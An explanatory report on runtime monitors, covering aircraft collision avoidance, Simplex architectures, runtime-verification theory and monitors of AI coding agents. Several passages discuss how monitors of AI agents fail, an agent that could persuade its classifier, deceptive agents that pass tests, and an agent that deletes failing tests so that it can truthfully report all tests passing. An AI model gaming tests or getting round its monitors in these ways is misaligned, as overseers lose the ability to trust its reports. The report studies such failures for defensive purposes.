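# Using simpler, more trusted models to monitor more capable ones at runtime

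## What a runtime monitor does

A runtime monitor checks another system's behaviour while that system runs, and can trigger a response when something looks wrong. Engineers build such monitors into aircraft, medical devices and ordinary software, and AI companies have more recently put them around language models that write code and run commands. Designers often choose a monitor much simpler than the system it watches, because people can test a small component thoroughly, or prove things about it, which they could not do for a large one. However, that simplicity may also prevent the monitor from noticing what a capable system is doing.

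### The four parts

Runtime monitoring has four parts: the system being monitored, the monitor, a decision rule that turns the monitor's readings into a response, and a fallback, which is the simple action or controller that takes over when the rule triggers it.

The F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is an example of a runtime monitor. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a flight over Arizona in May 2016 in which a student pilot passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while an instructor in another aircraft shouted over the radio. Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level, pulled the nose up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

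The watched system here is a human pilot flying a jet. The monitor predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a profile of the terrain. The decision rule is simply to act when the predicted path touches the profile. Air Force Reserve Command describes the fallback as an abrupt roll to upright and a pull of about 5 g until the aircraft is clear of the terrain. None of this requires knowing how to fly a combat mission.

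The decision rule is hard to get right because it has to trigger the fallback while the fallback can still work. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but braking can no longer save it. The rule should therefore test whether the fallback would still succeed from the current position, rather than whether something has already gone wrong. Triggering too early is also a fault. Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* lists three requirements for Auto GCAS in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Pilots fly low and in close formation on purpose, and the system must not interrupt them when they do.

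The same parts appear in Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. An agent is a language model that carries out tasks by running commands and editing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a setting in which the agent is the watched system and the monitor is a second language model, the classifier, which checks the agent's actions before they run. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, because Anthropic did not want the agent to talk the classifier into a bad decision. The decision rule combines a list of things to block, such as sending sensitive data outside the company, with a list of exceptions and a check on what the user authorised.

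The fallback is to refuse the action. The agent receives the reason and can look for another way. Anthropic's current documentation says that after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the ordinary prompts return and a person approves each action. The action also does not run if the classifier fails to return a verdict. Doing nothing is usually safe for a coding agent, whereas Auto GCAS needs a manoeuvre because doing nothing would not save a diving aircraft.

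Most file reads, and edits inside the project folder, skip Claude Code's classifier, so an error rate for the classifier covers only the actions that reach it.

### Why checking can be easier than doing

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, a 2008 position paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha, uses sorting programs to illustrate why a simple component can guard a complex one. In its example, programmers have a fast, complicated sorting program that they can't prove works. They also have bubble sort, a slow textbook method that keeps swapping neighbouring items until none are out of order, which they can prove works. They would like the speed of the fast program and the certainty of the slow one.

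Sha's design lets the fast program access the list only through a small proven component, which allows it to rearrange items but not to add, delete or alter them. When the fast program finishes, the component goes through the list once to check that each item is in order relative to the next. A timer limits how long the fast program can take. If it runs out of time or its answer fails the check, the system sorts the list with bubble sort instead.

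For a list of a million items, the check takes 999,999 comparisons, while bubble sort can take about 500 billion. The check does not depend on how the list was sorted, so the whole system gives a correct answer with any fast program, or even, as Sha remarks, with a human sorting by hand. The programmers can later replace the fast program without redoing the proof.

The guarantee depends on the ban on altering items, which is easy to overlook. A broken sorter that returned the number 7 a million times would pass the order check. A monitor tests only the property that somebody wrote down, so it misses any requirement that property leaves out.

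Hobbs and colleagues argue that a safety mechanism is generally simpler to verify than the controller it guards, because the mechanism can ignore all performance goals. Verifying it does not get harder as the controller grows more complex. The fallback can also be simple, because it too can ignore performance. *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of University of Illinois lecture slides based on Sha's, uses power steering as its example. The motor makes steering easy, but safety only requires that the driver can still steer when the power fails, and a mechanical linkage is enough for that.

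Sorting is easy to check because "in order" has a short, exact definition that anyone can test on the finished list. A flight computer's commands have no such test, because nobody can tell from one command whether it was the right one. Sha's Simplex architecture for control systems instead checks whether the command would leave the aircraft in a state that the simple controller can still handle.

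For AI agents, even that substitute is often missing. In one entry in Anthropic's incident log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel copies of a project's code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete them. Whether that was harmful depends on what the user meant, which can't be determined from a single pass through the data.

Sometimes the monitor can't see the relevant facts. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) tested monitors on simulated customer-service agents, where success depended on the final state of a database. A failed run and a successful one could end with the same hand-off to a human. A language model that judged the runs from their transcripts called 99% of them failures. To do better, it would probably have needed to inspect the database and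 know what should have been in it, and checking that is not much easier than doing the task.

### Three grounds for trust

Calling a monitor trusted means that people rely on it for some reason, and those reasons vary widely in strength.

The strongest basis for trusting a component is a mathematical proof that it meets an exact specification for every input the specification covers. Sha measures a program's complexity by the number of states someone would have to check to verify it, and puts the "residual" complexity of a formally verified program at zero, as long as people use it unchanged.

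Testing, including long service, is weaker but far more common. The Boeing 777 has a sophisticated main flight controller and a secondary one based on control laws that Boeing first developed for the 747. Sha's case for the secondary controller is that it was simple, well understood and had been in use for over 25 years. That record is very good evidence of how the controller behaves in the conditions those aircraft met, but weaker evidence of how it would behave in others.

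A third ground for trusting a model, peculiar to AI, is a judgement that it is too weak to deceive. A capable model might behave well under test while pursuing some other aim, and ordinary testing can't rule this out because such a model would pass. Some AI safety researchers therefore measure ability instead. They reason that a model too incompetent to think through a deception is presumably not carrying one out. As a result, people tend to trust weak models but not strong ones.

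This judgement concerns only honesty. A weak model can honestly report everything it detects and still detect very little. It is trusted because it is weak, and that weakness also makes it likely to miss things. Sha's bubble sort, by contrast, is slow but produces a list just as correct as the fast program's.

Only proof makes a monitor verifiable in the engineering sense. Verification, as Hobbs and colleagues use the term, means determining whether a system meets its requirements. A small language model normally has no requirement precise enough to prove ("flag harmful actions" is too vague), and there is no practical way to establish how it will behave on every text it might receive. Its users rely instead on test results and perhaps on the judgement that the model is weak.

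Some monitors in use are themselves capable models. Claude Code's default classifier is Claude Sonnet 5, and Anthropic's published case for the classifier rests on measured error rates. According to the documentation, Claude Code often uses the session's own model as the classifier when Sonnet 5 is unavailable, so the monitor is no simpler than the agent. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) points to a possible regress, in which a monitor that is itself an AI agent inherits the reliability limits of the agents it supervises and so needs a monitor of its own. On this view, designers need a monitor whose failures are independent of the agent's.

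### Before the action or after it

Auto GCAS and Claude Code's classifier both intervene before harm happens, while other monitors review the record afterwards. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI used one of these to review the work of its internal coding agents and pass worrying cases to its safety and security staff. OpenAI hoped that a faster version might eventually check actions before they ran.

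A monitor that blocks actions before they run must answer quickly, and each false alarm interrupts legitimate work. A monitor that reviews actions afterwards can take longer and can see how an episode ended, which often makes a doubtful action easier to interpret. But by then the model may already have deleted a file or leaked data. Review afterwards works best for harms that people can undo, or for patterns that build up over many actions.

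### Misses, false alarms and the base rate

A monitor can go wrong in two ways. The miss rate is the share of harmful cases it lets through, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Forgetting that these rates have different denominators causes a lot of confusion.

False alarms are easier to measure than misses. Anthropic could estimate its classifier's false alarm rate from 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, but it had only 52 real cases of an agent overstepping its instructions from which to estimate the miss rate. Because harmful cases are scarce, researchers usually estimate miss rates from small samples or from cases they made up.

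Many monitors produce a score, and the operator sets a threshold above which a score counts as an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more harm but also flags more innocent behaviour. One of Naagarajan and Streif's detectors caught 57.6% of failed runs when they let it flag 5% of good ones, 63.2% when they let it flag 10%, and 70.8% at 20%.

To compare monitors without choosing a threshold, researchers often use the AUC ("area under the curve"). The curve plots the share of harmful cases caught against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold. The area under it is the probability that a monitor rates a randomly chosen harmful case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one. The radiology paper *The meaning and use of the area under a receiver operating characteristic* (1982) explains this for medical scans, comparing diseased patients with healthy ones. A perfect monitor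 scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. In Naagarajan and Streif's main test, a detector that read the agent's internal activity scored 0.787, while the language model that read transcripts scored 0.433, no better than guessing.

AUC is useful, but it doesn't account for the base rate, the share of harmful cases among everything the monitor sees. The base rate largely determines how likely an alarm is to be correct. Suppose an agent takes a million actions, 100 of them harmful, and a monitor catches 80% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. It will raise 80 correct alarms and about 5,000 false ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms will be correct.

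| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | about 5,000 | about 994,900 | 999,900 |

There are about 5,080 alarms and 80 of them are real, or roughly 1.6%. In general, with base rate *b*, miss rate *m* and false alarm rate *f*, the share of alarms that are real is

(1 − *m*)*b* / [(1 − *m*)*b* + *f*(1 − *b*)].

Even catching every harmful action would barely raise the share of alarms that are real, to about 2%. Cutting the false alarm rate tenfold, to 0.05%, would raise that share to about 14%. For half of all alarms to be real, the monitor could flag only about one harmless action in 12,500.

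Computer security researchers have long known that when attacks are rare, even a low false alarm rate can make most alarms false. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson imagined a small computer installation that produced a million log records a day, about 20 of them traces of an attack. Even a detector that caught every attack would have to raise false alarms on only about 1 in 100,000 harmless records for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson concluded that false alarms, more than misses, limit what such detectors can do.

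A test set with many failed runs can hide how often a monitor's alarms would be false when failures are rare. Of the runs that Naagarajan and Streif used for their threshold figures, 87% had failed, so nearly 98% of alarms were correct at the 10% setting. They calculate that 25% of the same detector's alarms would be correct if one run in twenty failed, and 6% if one in a hundred did.

The rate in the example above, one harmful action in 10,000, may be higher than in some real systems. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI's monitor covered tens of millions of trajectories (records of an agent's work on a task) in five months and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them from the company's own deliberate tests. The alerts don't include missed cases, so they can't give the true base rate, but they suggest that serious misbehaviour was rare.

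Whether 1.6% is tolerable depends mostly on the fallback. In Claude Code, the agent typically just retries once after a false alarm, so stopping 80 harmful actions in a million is well worth 5,000 retries. If each alarm goes to a person, somebody has to read about 63 harmless cases for every harmful one. If the fallback is a 5 g pull during a low-level mission, a false alarm rate of 0.5% would make the aircraft unusable.

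## Proofs about what a monitor can detect and enforce

Sha's check on the sorted list works because the sorting program finishes. A web server or a flight computer may run for months, so a monitor has to judge the system by what it has done so far. The field of runtime verification studies how to do this by checking a running system's events against a formally stated property. Its central theorems establish which properties a monitor can check or enforce. Many of the limits come from what the monitor can observe and do, so making it more capable doesn't remove them.

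### From a written rule to a verdict

An event is anything the watched system does that the monitor can record, and a trace is the sequence of events so far. Suppose a database sometimes raises an intrusion alert, and its owners want the rule "after an alert, no write until the all-clear". Engineers often write such rules in linear temporal logic, which adds a few operators about time to ordinary logic: G ("at every step from now on"), F ("at some step from now on"), X ("at the next step") and U ("until"). The rule becomes

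G(alert → (¬write W clear)).

Here ¬ means "not", and W is a weaker version of "until". If the all-clear never comes, no write may ever happen. The ordinary "until", U, also requires the all-clear to come eventually, and no monitor could ever report a violation of that requirement.

Software then translates the formula into an automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states that moves between them as events arrive. This rule needs three states. Each row below describes one state, giving the next state for each event and the verdict the automaton returns while in that state.

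| State | alert | write | all-clear | other event | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Locked | Normal | Normal | Normal | not yet known |
| Locked | Locked | Violated | Normal | Locked | not yet known |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated | violated |

An example trace is write, alert, read, all-clear, write, alert, write. The automaton starts in Normal, and the first write leaves it there. The alert moves it to Locked, the read changes nothing, and the all-clear returns it to Normal, so the second write is also harmless. The second alert locks it again, and the third write moves it to Violated, where it stays whatever happens afterwards. It returns "not yet known" after each of the first six events and "violated" after the seventh.

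This automaton can never return "satisfied", because another alert and another write could always follow. Some other rules do allow that verdict, such as the rule in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2007) that some bad event must not happen before a program calls its start-up function. Once the program has made that call without an earlier bad event, nothing later can break the rule.

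Bauer and colleagues define the verdict as "violated" if no continuation of the trace would satisfy the property, "satisfied" if every continuation would, and "not yet known" otherwise. They argue that using only two verdicts is misleading because it doesn't distinguish a rule that can no longer be broken from one that hasn't been broken yet. Under their definition, the monitor also raises the alarm as early as possible, at the first event after which a violation is certain.

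*A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025) describes how to build such a monitor for any formula. The monitor runs two automata, one tracking whether the property can still be true and the other tracking whether its negation can. It returns "violated" when the property has become impossible and "satisfied" when the negation has.

Running the monitor takes little computation, because it only has to store its current state and look up the next one. In the later journal version of their paper, Bauer and colleagues built monitors for a standard collection of temporal rules, and almost all had fewer than 100 states and transitions in total. A monitor's size depends on the rule and not on the watched system, which can be a black box. Model checking, which examines every possible run in advance, needs a full model of the system and often involves more states than it can feasibly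 check. Runtime verification, however, covers only the run it observes.

Engineers have used the method on aerospace software. *A Foundation for Runtime Monitoring* (2017) lists NASA's Mars Rover software, financial systems and video games among the method's applications. With NASA's Copilot, engineers describe a property in terms of streams of data such as sensor readings, and the tool generates a C program that checks the property using a fixed amount of memory.

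### What a finite trace can settle

The alert rule is a safety property, in a technical sense of the word: it requires that something bad never happens, and any breach shows up after finitely many events. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), give definitions that amount to the following, where *P*(σ) means that the execution σ satisfies the property:

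- Safety: if *P*(σ) is false, then σ has a finite beginning σ′ such that *P*(τ) is false for every τ that starts with σ′.
- Liveness: every finite σ has some extension τ for which *P*(τ) is true.

"Every request is eventually answered", or G(request → F answer), is a liveness property. However long a trace the monitor has recorded, the property will hold if the system answers all outstanding requests and receives no more, and it will fail if the system receives one more request and never answers it. The monitor's only correct verdict is therefore always "not yet known". The standard term for a trace from which no verdict can ever follow is "ugly", while traces that settle the matter are "good" or "bad" (Bollig, 2026, in *Runtime Verification*). Every trace is ugly for this property, including the empty one.

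The usual remedy is to add a deadline. "Every request is answered within 30 seconds" is a safety property, because a monitor can detect a breach as soon as the time runs out. But the deadline changes the requirement, since an answer after 31 seconds would violate the new rule and still satisfy the original.

Amir Pnueli and Aleksandr Zaks introduced the formal notion of monitorability in 2006. A property is monitorable after a trace *u* if some finite continuation *v* exists for which the combined trace *uv* gives a verdict of "satisfied" or "violated". On the usual reading, a property is monitorable if this holds for every *u*, so that a verdict is always still possible. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019) argues that Pnueli and Zaks seem to have meant the weaker condition that this holds for at least one *u*.

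One of Bollig's exercises gives a property that passes the weaker test but fails the usual one: "*p* holds at the second step, or *p* holds infinitely often". If *p* holds at the second step, the monitor returns "satisfied". If not, the verdict depends on whether *p* holds infinitely often, which no finite trace can show.

Every safety property is monitorable on either reading. After any trace, either no continuation can violate the property, so the monitor can already report "satisfied", or some continuation does violate it, and by the definition of safety that violation becomes irreversible after finitely many events. Bauer and colleagues showed that some monitorable properties are neither safety properties nor co-safety properties, which are those whose satisfaction can always be confirmed after finitely many events.

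Monitorability in this sense doesn't guarantee that a monitor can raise an alarm, though. "The program eventually shuts down" is monitorable because a monitor can confirm it once the program shuts down. But a monitor can never report a violation, because the program might still shut down later. The computer scientist Fred Schneider's rival definition counts only safety properties as monitorable, and *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (2026) reports that studies still generally use one definition or the other. Schneider's seems the better guide to what a safety monitor can catch.

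### Stopping, inserting and holding back

Schneider's definition comes from work on enforcement, where the monitor has to prevent violations, not just report them. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider considered monitors that follow a program's steps and halt it when the next step would break the policy. Firewalls and most operating system protections work this way. Schneider proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties.

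The monitor observes only the current run, so the policy must be one that each run satisfies or violates independently of other runs. The program might stop at any moment, so the monitor must stop an unacceptable run even if later steps could make it acceptable. Any intervention must also come after finitely many steps. Together these conditions define a safety property.

In Schneider's example, a customer pays a seller for a service. A monitor can then stop the seller's program from doing anything except deliver the service, but it can't make the program deliver, because the program can simply do nothing.

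Monitors fail to enforce rules about information flow for a different reason. Whether a message reveals a secret depends partly on what the program would have sent if the secret had been different, and the monitor has no access to those other runs. Designers can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as "send nothing after reading a file", which takes two states in one of Schneider's automata. This blocks the leak but also many harmless messages. A monitor proven to enforce its rule perfectly can therefore still have a high false alarm rate if that rule is stricter than the one people wanted.

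A monitor can't enforce every safety property by halting the program. For example, "nobody waits more than 30 seconds for a resource" is a safety property, and a monitor can detect a breach, but halting the program can't prevent one because the clock keeps running. Halting does work if the limit is a number of program steps instead of seconds.

Ligatti and colleagues asked what a monitor gains if it may also suppress the program's actions or insert its own. They required it to be sound, meaning that its output always obeys the policy, and transparent, meaning that it leaves runs that already obey the policy unchanged in effect. The monitor gains power by holding back the program's actions while the program runs as if they had gone through, then releasing them together once the whole sequence is acceptable, much as a database does with a transaction.

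A monitor that can hold back a program's actions and release them later can enforce the rule "a program that does anything must eventually perform an audit", which is not a safety property. It holds back every action until the audit happens. If the audit never happens, the monitor releases nothing, which also satisfies the rule. More generally, such a monitor can enforce any reasonable "renewal" property, meaning one where an infinite run is valid exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes are valid. All safety properties and some liveness properties are renewal properties.

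A monitor that withholds actions until they satisfy a rule cannot enforce "every opened resource is eventually closed." A program can open a new file each time before closing the last one, so that it eventually closes every file but always has one open. The monitor would then never reach a point where it could release the actions. Limited memory further restricts what these monitors can enforce. *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021), which applies them to industrial controllers, notes that versions with finitely many states can enforce only some of the properties that finite automata can describe.

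Pretending also fails when the outside world has to respond. As Ligatti and colleagues point out, a monitor can't pretend to send an email, wait for the reply and then decide that the email should never have gone out. This matters a lot for AI agents, which send messages, move money and call other companies' services. *What Can Be Enforced* (Ray, 2026) proves that a monitor can enforce only safety properties if it must decide on each of an agent's actions before the action takes irreversible effect. This remains true even if the monitor can substitute a different action.

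Ray's example of an unenforceable rule is "every pay is eventually followed by a confirm". If the monitor allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and if it blocks the payment, it may block an agent that was about to confirm. If the business can require confirmation first, the rule becomes "no payment before a confirmation", which is a safety property that a monitor can enforce.

### Shields for learned controllers

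Halting a program often doesn't help when it controls something physical, such as a diving aircraft. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) instead use a monitor that plans ahead. This monitor, called a "shield", sits between a reinforcement learning program, which learns by trial and error from rewards, and its surroundings. The shield can either give the learner a list of safe actions before it chooses, or replace an unsafe choice with a safe one afterwards. The second arrangement also works for a controller that has finished learning and has no information about the shield.

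Their example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second, and users draw off between 0 and 1. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. If the learner opens the valve at 94 litres, 6 more litres may come in before it can close again, which takes the tank to its limit. At 93 litres the worst case is 99. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres.

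Alshiekh and colleagues find such limits automatically by treating the problem as a game. The shield picks actions, and the environment determines how the water level responds. A state is winning if, from there, the shield can keep the tank within its limits forever, whatever the environment does. The tank's game has 602 states, and a standard algorithm finds the winning ones before the learner starts. At run time, the shield allows an action only if every possible response leads to another winning state.

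A shielded system provably never breaks the rule, and the shield provably interferes as little as possible, meaning that it forbids an action only if the action would be dangerous in some environment that fits the model. The shield would still stop the learner from opening the valve at 94 litres while somebody was running a bath, even though the level would probably have stayed below 100.

Like Sha's guarantee for sorting, the shield's guarantee holds for any learner, but it depends on the model of the surroundings. If the actual inflow could reach 3 litres a second, the shield would allow the valve to open at 93 litres and the tank could overflow. In the game, any behaviour outside the model counts as a win for the shield, so the proof doesn't cover such cases. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) develops a related design that switches to a fallback controller instead of correcting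 single actions.

### What the proofs take for granted

The standard theory assumes that the monitor receives every relevant event. Schneider points out that a ban on sending messages after reading a file works only if the developers have found every way the program can send a message, including obscure ones. They also have to keep the program from tampering with the monitor. In the database example, if the monitor doesn't record writes made through a backup tool, such a write would leave the automaton in Locked and raise no alarm.

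Some faults leave no evidence in the events that the monitor receives. Bollig describes a system that shows the monitor the same signal at every step, whether or not a hidden error has occurred. No monitor, however capable, can detect that error. If the error always leads to a different signal later, a monitor can detect it, but if that signal may take arbitrarily long to appear, there is no upper limit on how long detection takes.

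The proofs also need a property defined in terms of recorded events. Ray gives three rules for an assistant that handles email and payments. "Never send any recipient more than a set amount per day" needs a running total for each recipient. "Send nothing after the user revokes access" needs an automaton with two states. "Never email personal information to an unapproved recipient" needs a fallible judge to decide whether a message contains personal information. The automaton's proof still holds if the judge is always right, but in practice the whole monitor has the judge's miss rate and false alarm rate.

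A threshold that keeps the miss rate low can also block most harmless inputs. Ray tested language models as judges on 132 short instructions, 35 of them harmful. With a threshold meant to keep the miss rate below 10%, the small open model Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of the harmful instructions but blocked 78% of the harmless ones. It blocked so many partly because only 17 or 18 harmful examples were available for setting the threshold, so the method had to choose one that caught all of them.

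"Do not deceive the user" is harder to enforce. The rule is simple to write formally, as G ¬deceive, and a two-state automaton would enforce it if each of an agent's messages were reliably labeled as deceptive or not. Producing those labels is difficult because whether a message is deceptive normally depends on what the agent believed and what it was trying to achieve, neither of which is an event in the log. For example, a coding agent that reports that all the tests pass when they don't may have misread the results or lied about them. If both cases leave identical traces, as they can, a monitor limited to the trace can't tell them apart, as with Bollig's hidden error.

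One could instead ask whether the agent would have made the same report if it had believed the tests failed. But answering that requires comparing the actual run with runs that never happened, so, like information flow, the question falls outside Schneider's class.

Engineers can write down narrower rules today, such as "never report that the tests pass unless a test run has succeeded since the last edit". This is a safety property, and a small automaton can check it as long as the agent makes its report in a fixed format. The automaton would stop the false report whether the agent was lying or mistaken, but it would not stop an agent that deleted the failing tests, ran the rest successfully and then truthfully reported that all the tests pass.

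## Proofs that a simple controller can protect a complex one

The shield for the hot-water tank came from a search through 602 states. A car or an aircraft has too many states to search exhaustively, because its position and speed vary continuously. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and others developed in the 1990s, engineers start with a simple controller that they can prove safe, then work out the states from which it could still rescue the system.

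Simplex began as a way to upgrade software safely. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) described factories that kept outdated programs because one bad change could halt production. Running several copies of a controller and taking a majority vote didn't solve this. The old copies outvoted the new ones until engineers had upgraded a majority, and then any bug in the new version determined the output.

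A Simplex system has an advanced controller that performs well but is unverified, a proven baseline controller, and a decision module that switches between them. In this report's terms, the advanced controller is the watched system, the baseline controller is the fallback, and the decision module combines the monitor with the decision rule. Sha and colleagues demonstrated this with a personal computer that balanced an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over without constant correction. They invited the audience to rewrite the control software while it ran and add any bugs they liked. The changes could improve the balancing but not make it worse.

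Sha set out the general idea, which the sorting example illustrates, in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*.

### The recoverable region

The decision module has to act while the baseline controller can still cope. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define this condition exactly. Let *s* be the state of the system, *f*(*s*, *a*) the state one decision step later if the system carries out command *a*, and β(*s*) the command that the baseline controller would give in state *s*. The recoverable region *R* is the largest set of states for which:

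- no state in *R* is unsafe;
- if *s* is in *R*, then *f*(*s*, β(*s*)) is also in *R*.

The decision module lets the advanced controller's command *a* through only if *f*(*s*, *a*) is in *R*. Otherwise it uses β(*s*).

The safety proof is an induction over decision steps. Suppose the system starts in *R*, and consider any step at which it is still there. If the module lets the advanced controller's command through, it has already checked that the next state is in *R*. If it uses the baseline controller's command, the next state is in *R* by the second property. The system is therefore in *R* after either command and, by induction, at every step. Since *R* contains no unsafe states, the system never becomes unsafe.

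Like the guarantees for sorting and shields, the Simplex guarantee holds whatever the advanced controller does, including deliberate sabotage. This makes Simplex attractive for learned controllers. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still bases its runtime protection on Simplex because realistic learning-based systems cannot yet be completely verified.

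The proof also works for any smaller set with the same two properties, but the baseline controller takes over earlier than necessary. Engineers often have to accept this because, as Hobbs and colleagues note, the usual methods for computing such sets scale badly to complex systems and may find a set much smaller than the largest possible one.

### A car approaching an obstacle

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a fixed obstacle, and its baseline controller brakes as hard as possible. A car moving at speed *v* and braking at *b* stops in *v*²/(2*b*) metres. If the brakes guarantee 5 m/s², the car needs 40 m, and the recoverable region contains every combination of speed and distance in which the distance exceeds *v*²/10. As the car brakes, the distance it still needs shrinks by exactly the distance it covers, so a car that starts braking inside the region stays inside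 it.

The decision module can't wait for the 40 m mark. It makes a decision only every 0.1 s, and in between the advanced controller might accelerate, at worst at 2 m/s². The car would then travel

20 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 2.01 m

before the next decision and reach 20.2 m/s. Stopping from that speed takes 20.2²/10 = 40.8 m. The switch must therefore act at about 42.8 m from the obstacle.

If the road might be wet, the engineers may be willing to guarantee only 4 m/s².

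| Guaranteed braking | Travel before next decision | Stopping distance from 20.2 m/s | Switch must act at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | 2.01 m | 40.8 m | 42.8 m |
| 4 m/s² | 2.01 m | 51.0 m | 53.0 m |

In the cautious car, the simple controller takes over about 10 m earlier. The car can still approach to 42.8 m under the advanced controller, but only if it has slowed to about 17.9 m/s. On a dry day, when the brakes actually deliver 5 m/s², every takeover between 53.0 m and 42.8 m is a false alarm.

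Overestimating the brakes is worse than underestimating them. Suppose the engineers assume the brakes can slow the car at 5 m/s², but they deliver only 4 m/s². A car that barely passes the check at 42.8 m, accelerates for one step and then brakes will hit the obstacle at about 9 m/s.

### Checking a plan instead of proving a controller

Proving the baseline controller and finding its recoverable region are often the hardest parts of building a Simplex system. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove the need to do either in advance. Their baseline controller may be unverified and even wrong, because the decision module checks each of its plans before relying on it. Each decision step goes as follows:

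1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The baseline controller proposes a backup plan that starts with that command, such as "do this, then brake to a stop".
3. The decision module simulates the plan and tests whether the system would stay safe throughout it and forever afterwards.
4. If the plan passes, the module stores it in place of the old one. If the plan fails or the test takes too long, the module keeps the old plan.
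5. The system carries out the next command in the stored plan.

The induction now shows that the stored plan is always safe. If the plan is safe, the rest of it is still safe after its first command, and only another safe plan can replace it. The proof requires a safe initial plan and a decision module that never accepts an unsafe one.

Mehmood and colleagues tried this on simulated F-16 fighters flying towards each other across a circle. Their baseline controller was a set of neural networks based on a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, which people had mostly analysed with only two aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks on their own let two pass within 175 feet of each other. With the plan checks and a required separation of 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet. Fifteen aircraft also crossed safely, with a closest approach of 1,500.5 feet.

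The checks could also reduce interference. With four aircraft, the networks alone kept them at least 5,342 feet apart, much farther than necessary. The checked version let them come within 1,600 feet of each other and turned them less from their straight paths.

This design takes a lot of computing time. On a laptop, the simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft. Simulating a minute of flight for fifteen aircraft one after another would therefore take about 16 seconds, but the system chose a new command every two seconds. If a check is slow, the system can stay safe by following the stored plan, but the advanced controller is not in control in the meantime.

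### Returning control and retraining

In the original Simplex, a faulty advanced controller stays disabled until a person turns it back on. Phan and colleagues propose Neural Simplex, in which the advanced controller is a neural network. Their design retrains the network while it is disabled and returns control to it automatically once the danger has passed.

They tested it on a simulated rover driving through a field of obstacles. At its top speed of 0.8 m/s, the rover must stay at least 0.41 m from any obstacle to be recoverable. The network gets control back only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away, and the gap between these two distances prevents control from switching back and forth between the two controllers. While the baseline controller drives, the network keeps proposing commands that the rover does not carry out. Retraining heavily penalises the network for any of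 these commands that would have taken the rover out of the recoverable region.

The baseline controller stepped in during 456 of 10,000 runs. To measure the effect of the retraining, Phan and colleagues then tested the network on its own from 1,000 starting positions. After retraining, the number of runs in which it gave an unrecoverable command fell from 100 to 8, and the number in which it reached its target rose from 865 to 970.

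A related experiment with an inverted pendulum suggests that a monitor can also keep a network from learning from its mistakes. When the training process replaced each unrecoverable command with the baseline controller's command and trained the network on the replacement, the finished network gave an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs. When the training process instead penalised the network for its own unrecoverable commands, the finished network gave none.

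### Correcting commands gradually

Simplex either leaves a command alone or replaces it entirely, so a passenger in the example car would feel nothing until 42.8 m and then an emergency stop. Control barrier functions allow gentler corrections. Engineers choose a function *h* that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge, and require that

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*kh*,

where *k* is a positive constant. Far inside the region *h* may fall quickly, but at the edge it may not fall at all. Among the commands that meet this condition, a filter picks the one closest to what the advanced controller wanted.

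For a car at distance *d* from the obstacle, a suitable function is *h* = 2*bd* − *v*². The condition limits the car's acceleration to at most *kh*/(2*v*) − *b*. Suppose *b* = 5 m/s², *k* = 0.5 per second, and the car is travelling at 20 m/s. At 100 m it may accelerate freely, because the limit is 2.5 m/s² and the engine can produce only 2 m/s². At 80 m it may no longer accelerate. At 60 m it must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more, and at 40 m it must brake fully.

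The filter is smoother than the switch but starts to interfere much earlier. Raising *k* to 2 would delay the interference until 54 m and make the correction sharper. The filter still needs a fallback, because an allowed command is guaranteed to exist only if full braking always meets the condition. Designers can also use a barrier function to set the switching point in an ordinary Simplex system. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) tested this on a simulated microgrid, a small local power network, and found that the switch happened only shortly before a violation would have become unavoidable.

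### The assumptions behind the proof

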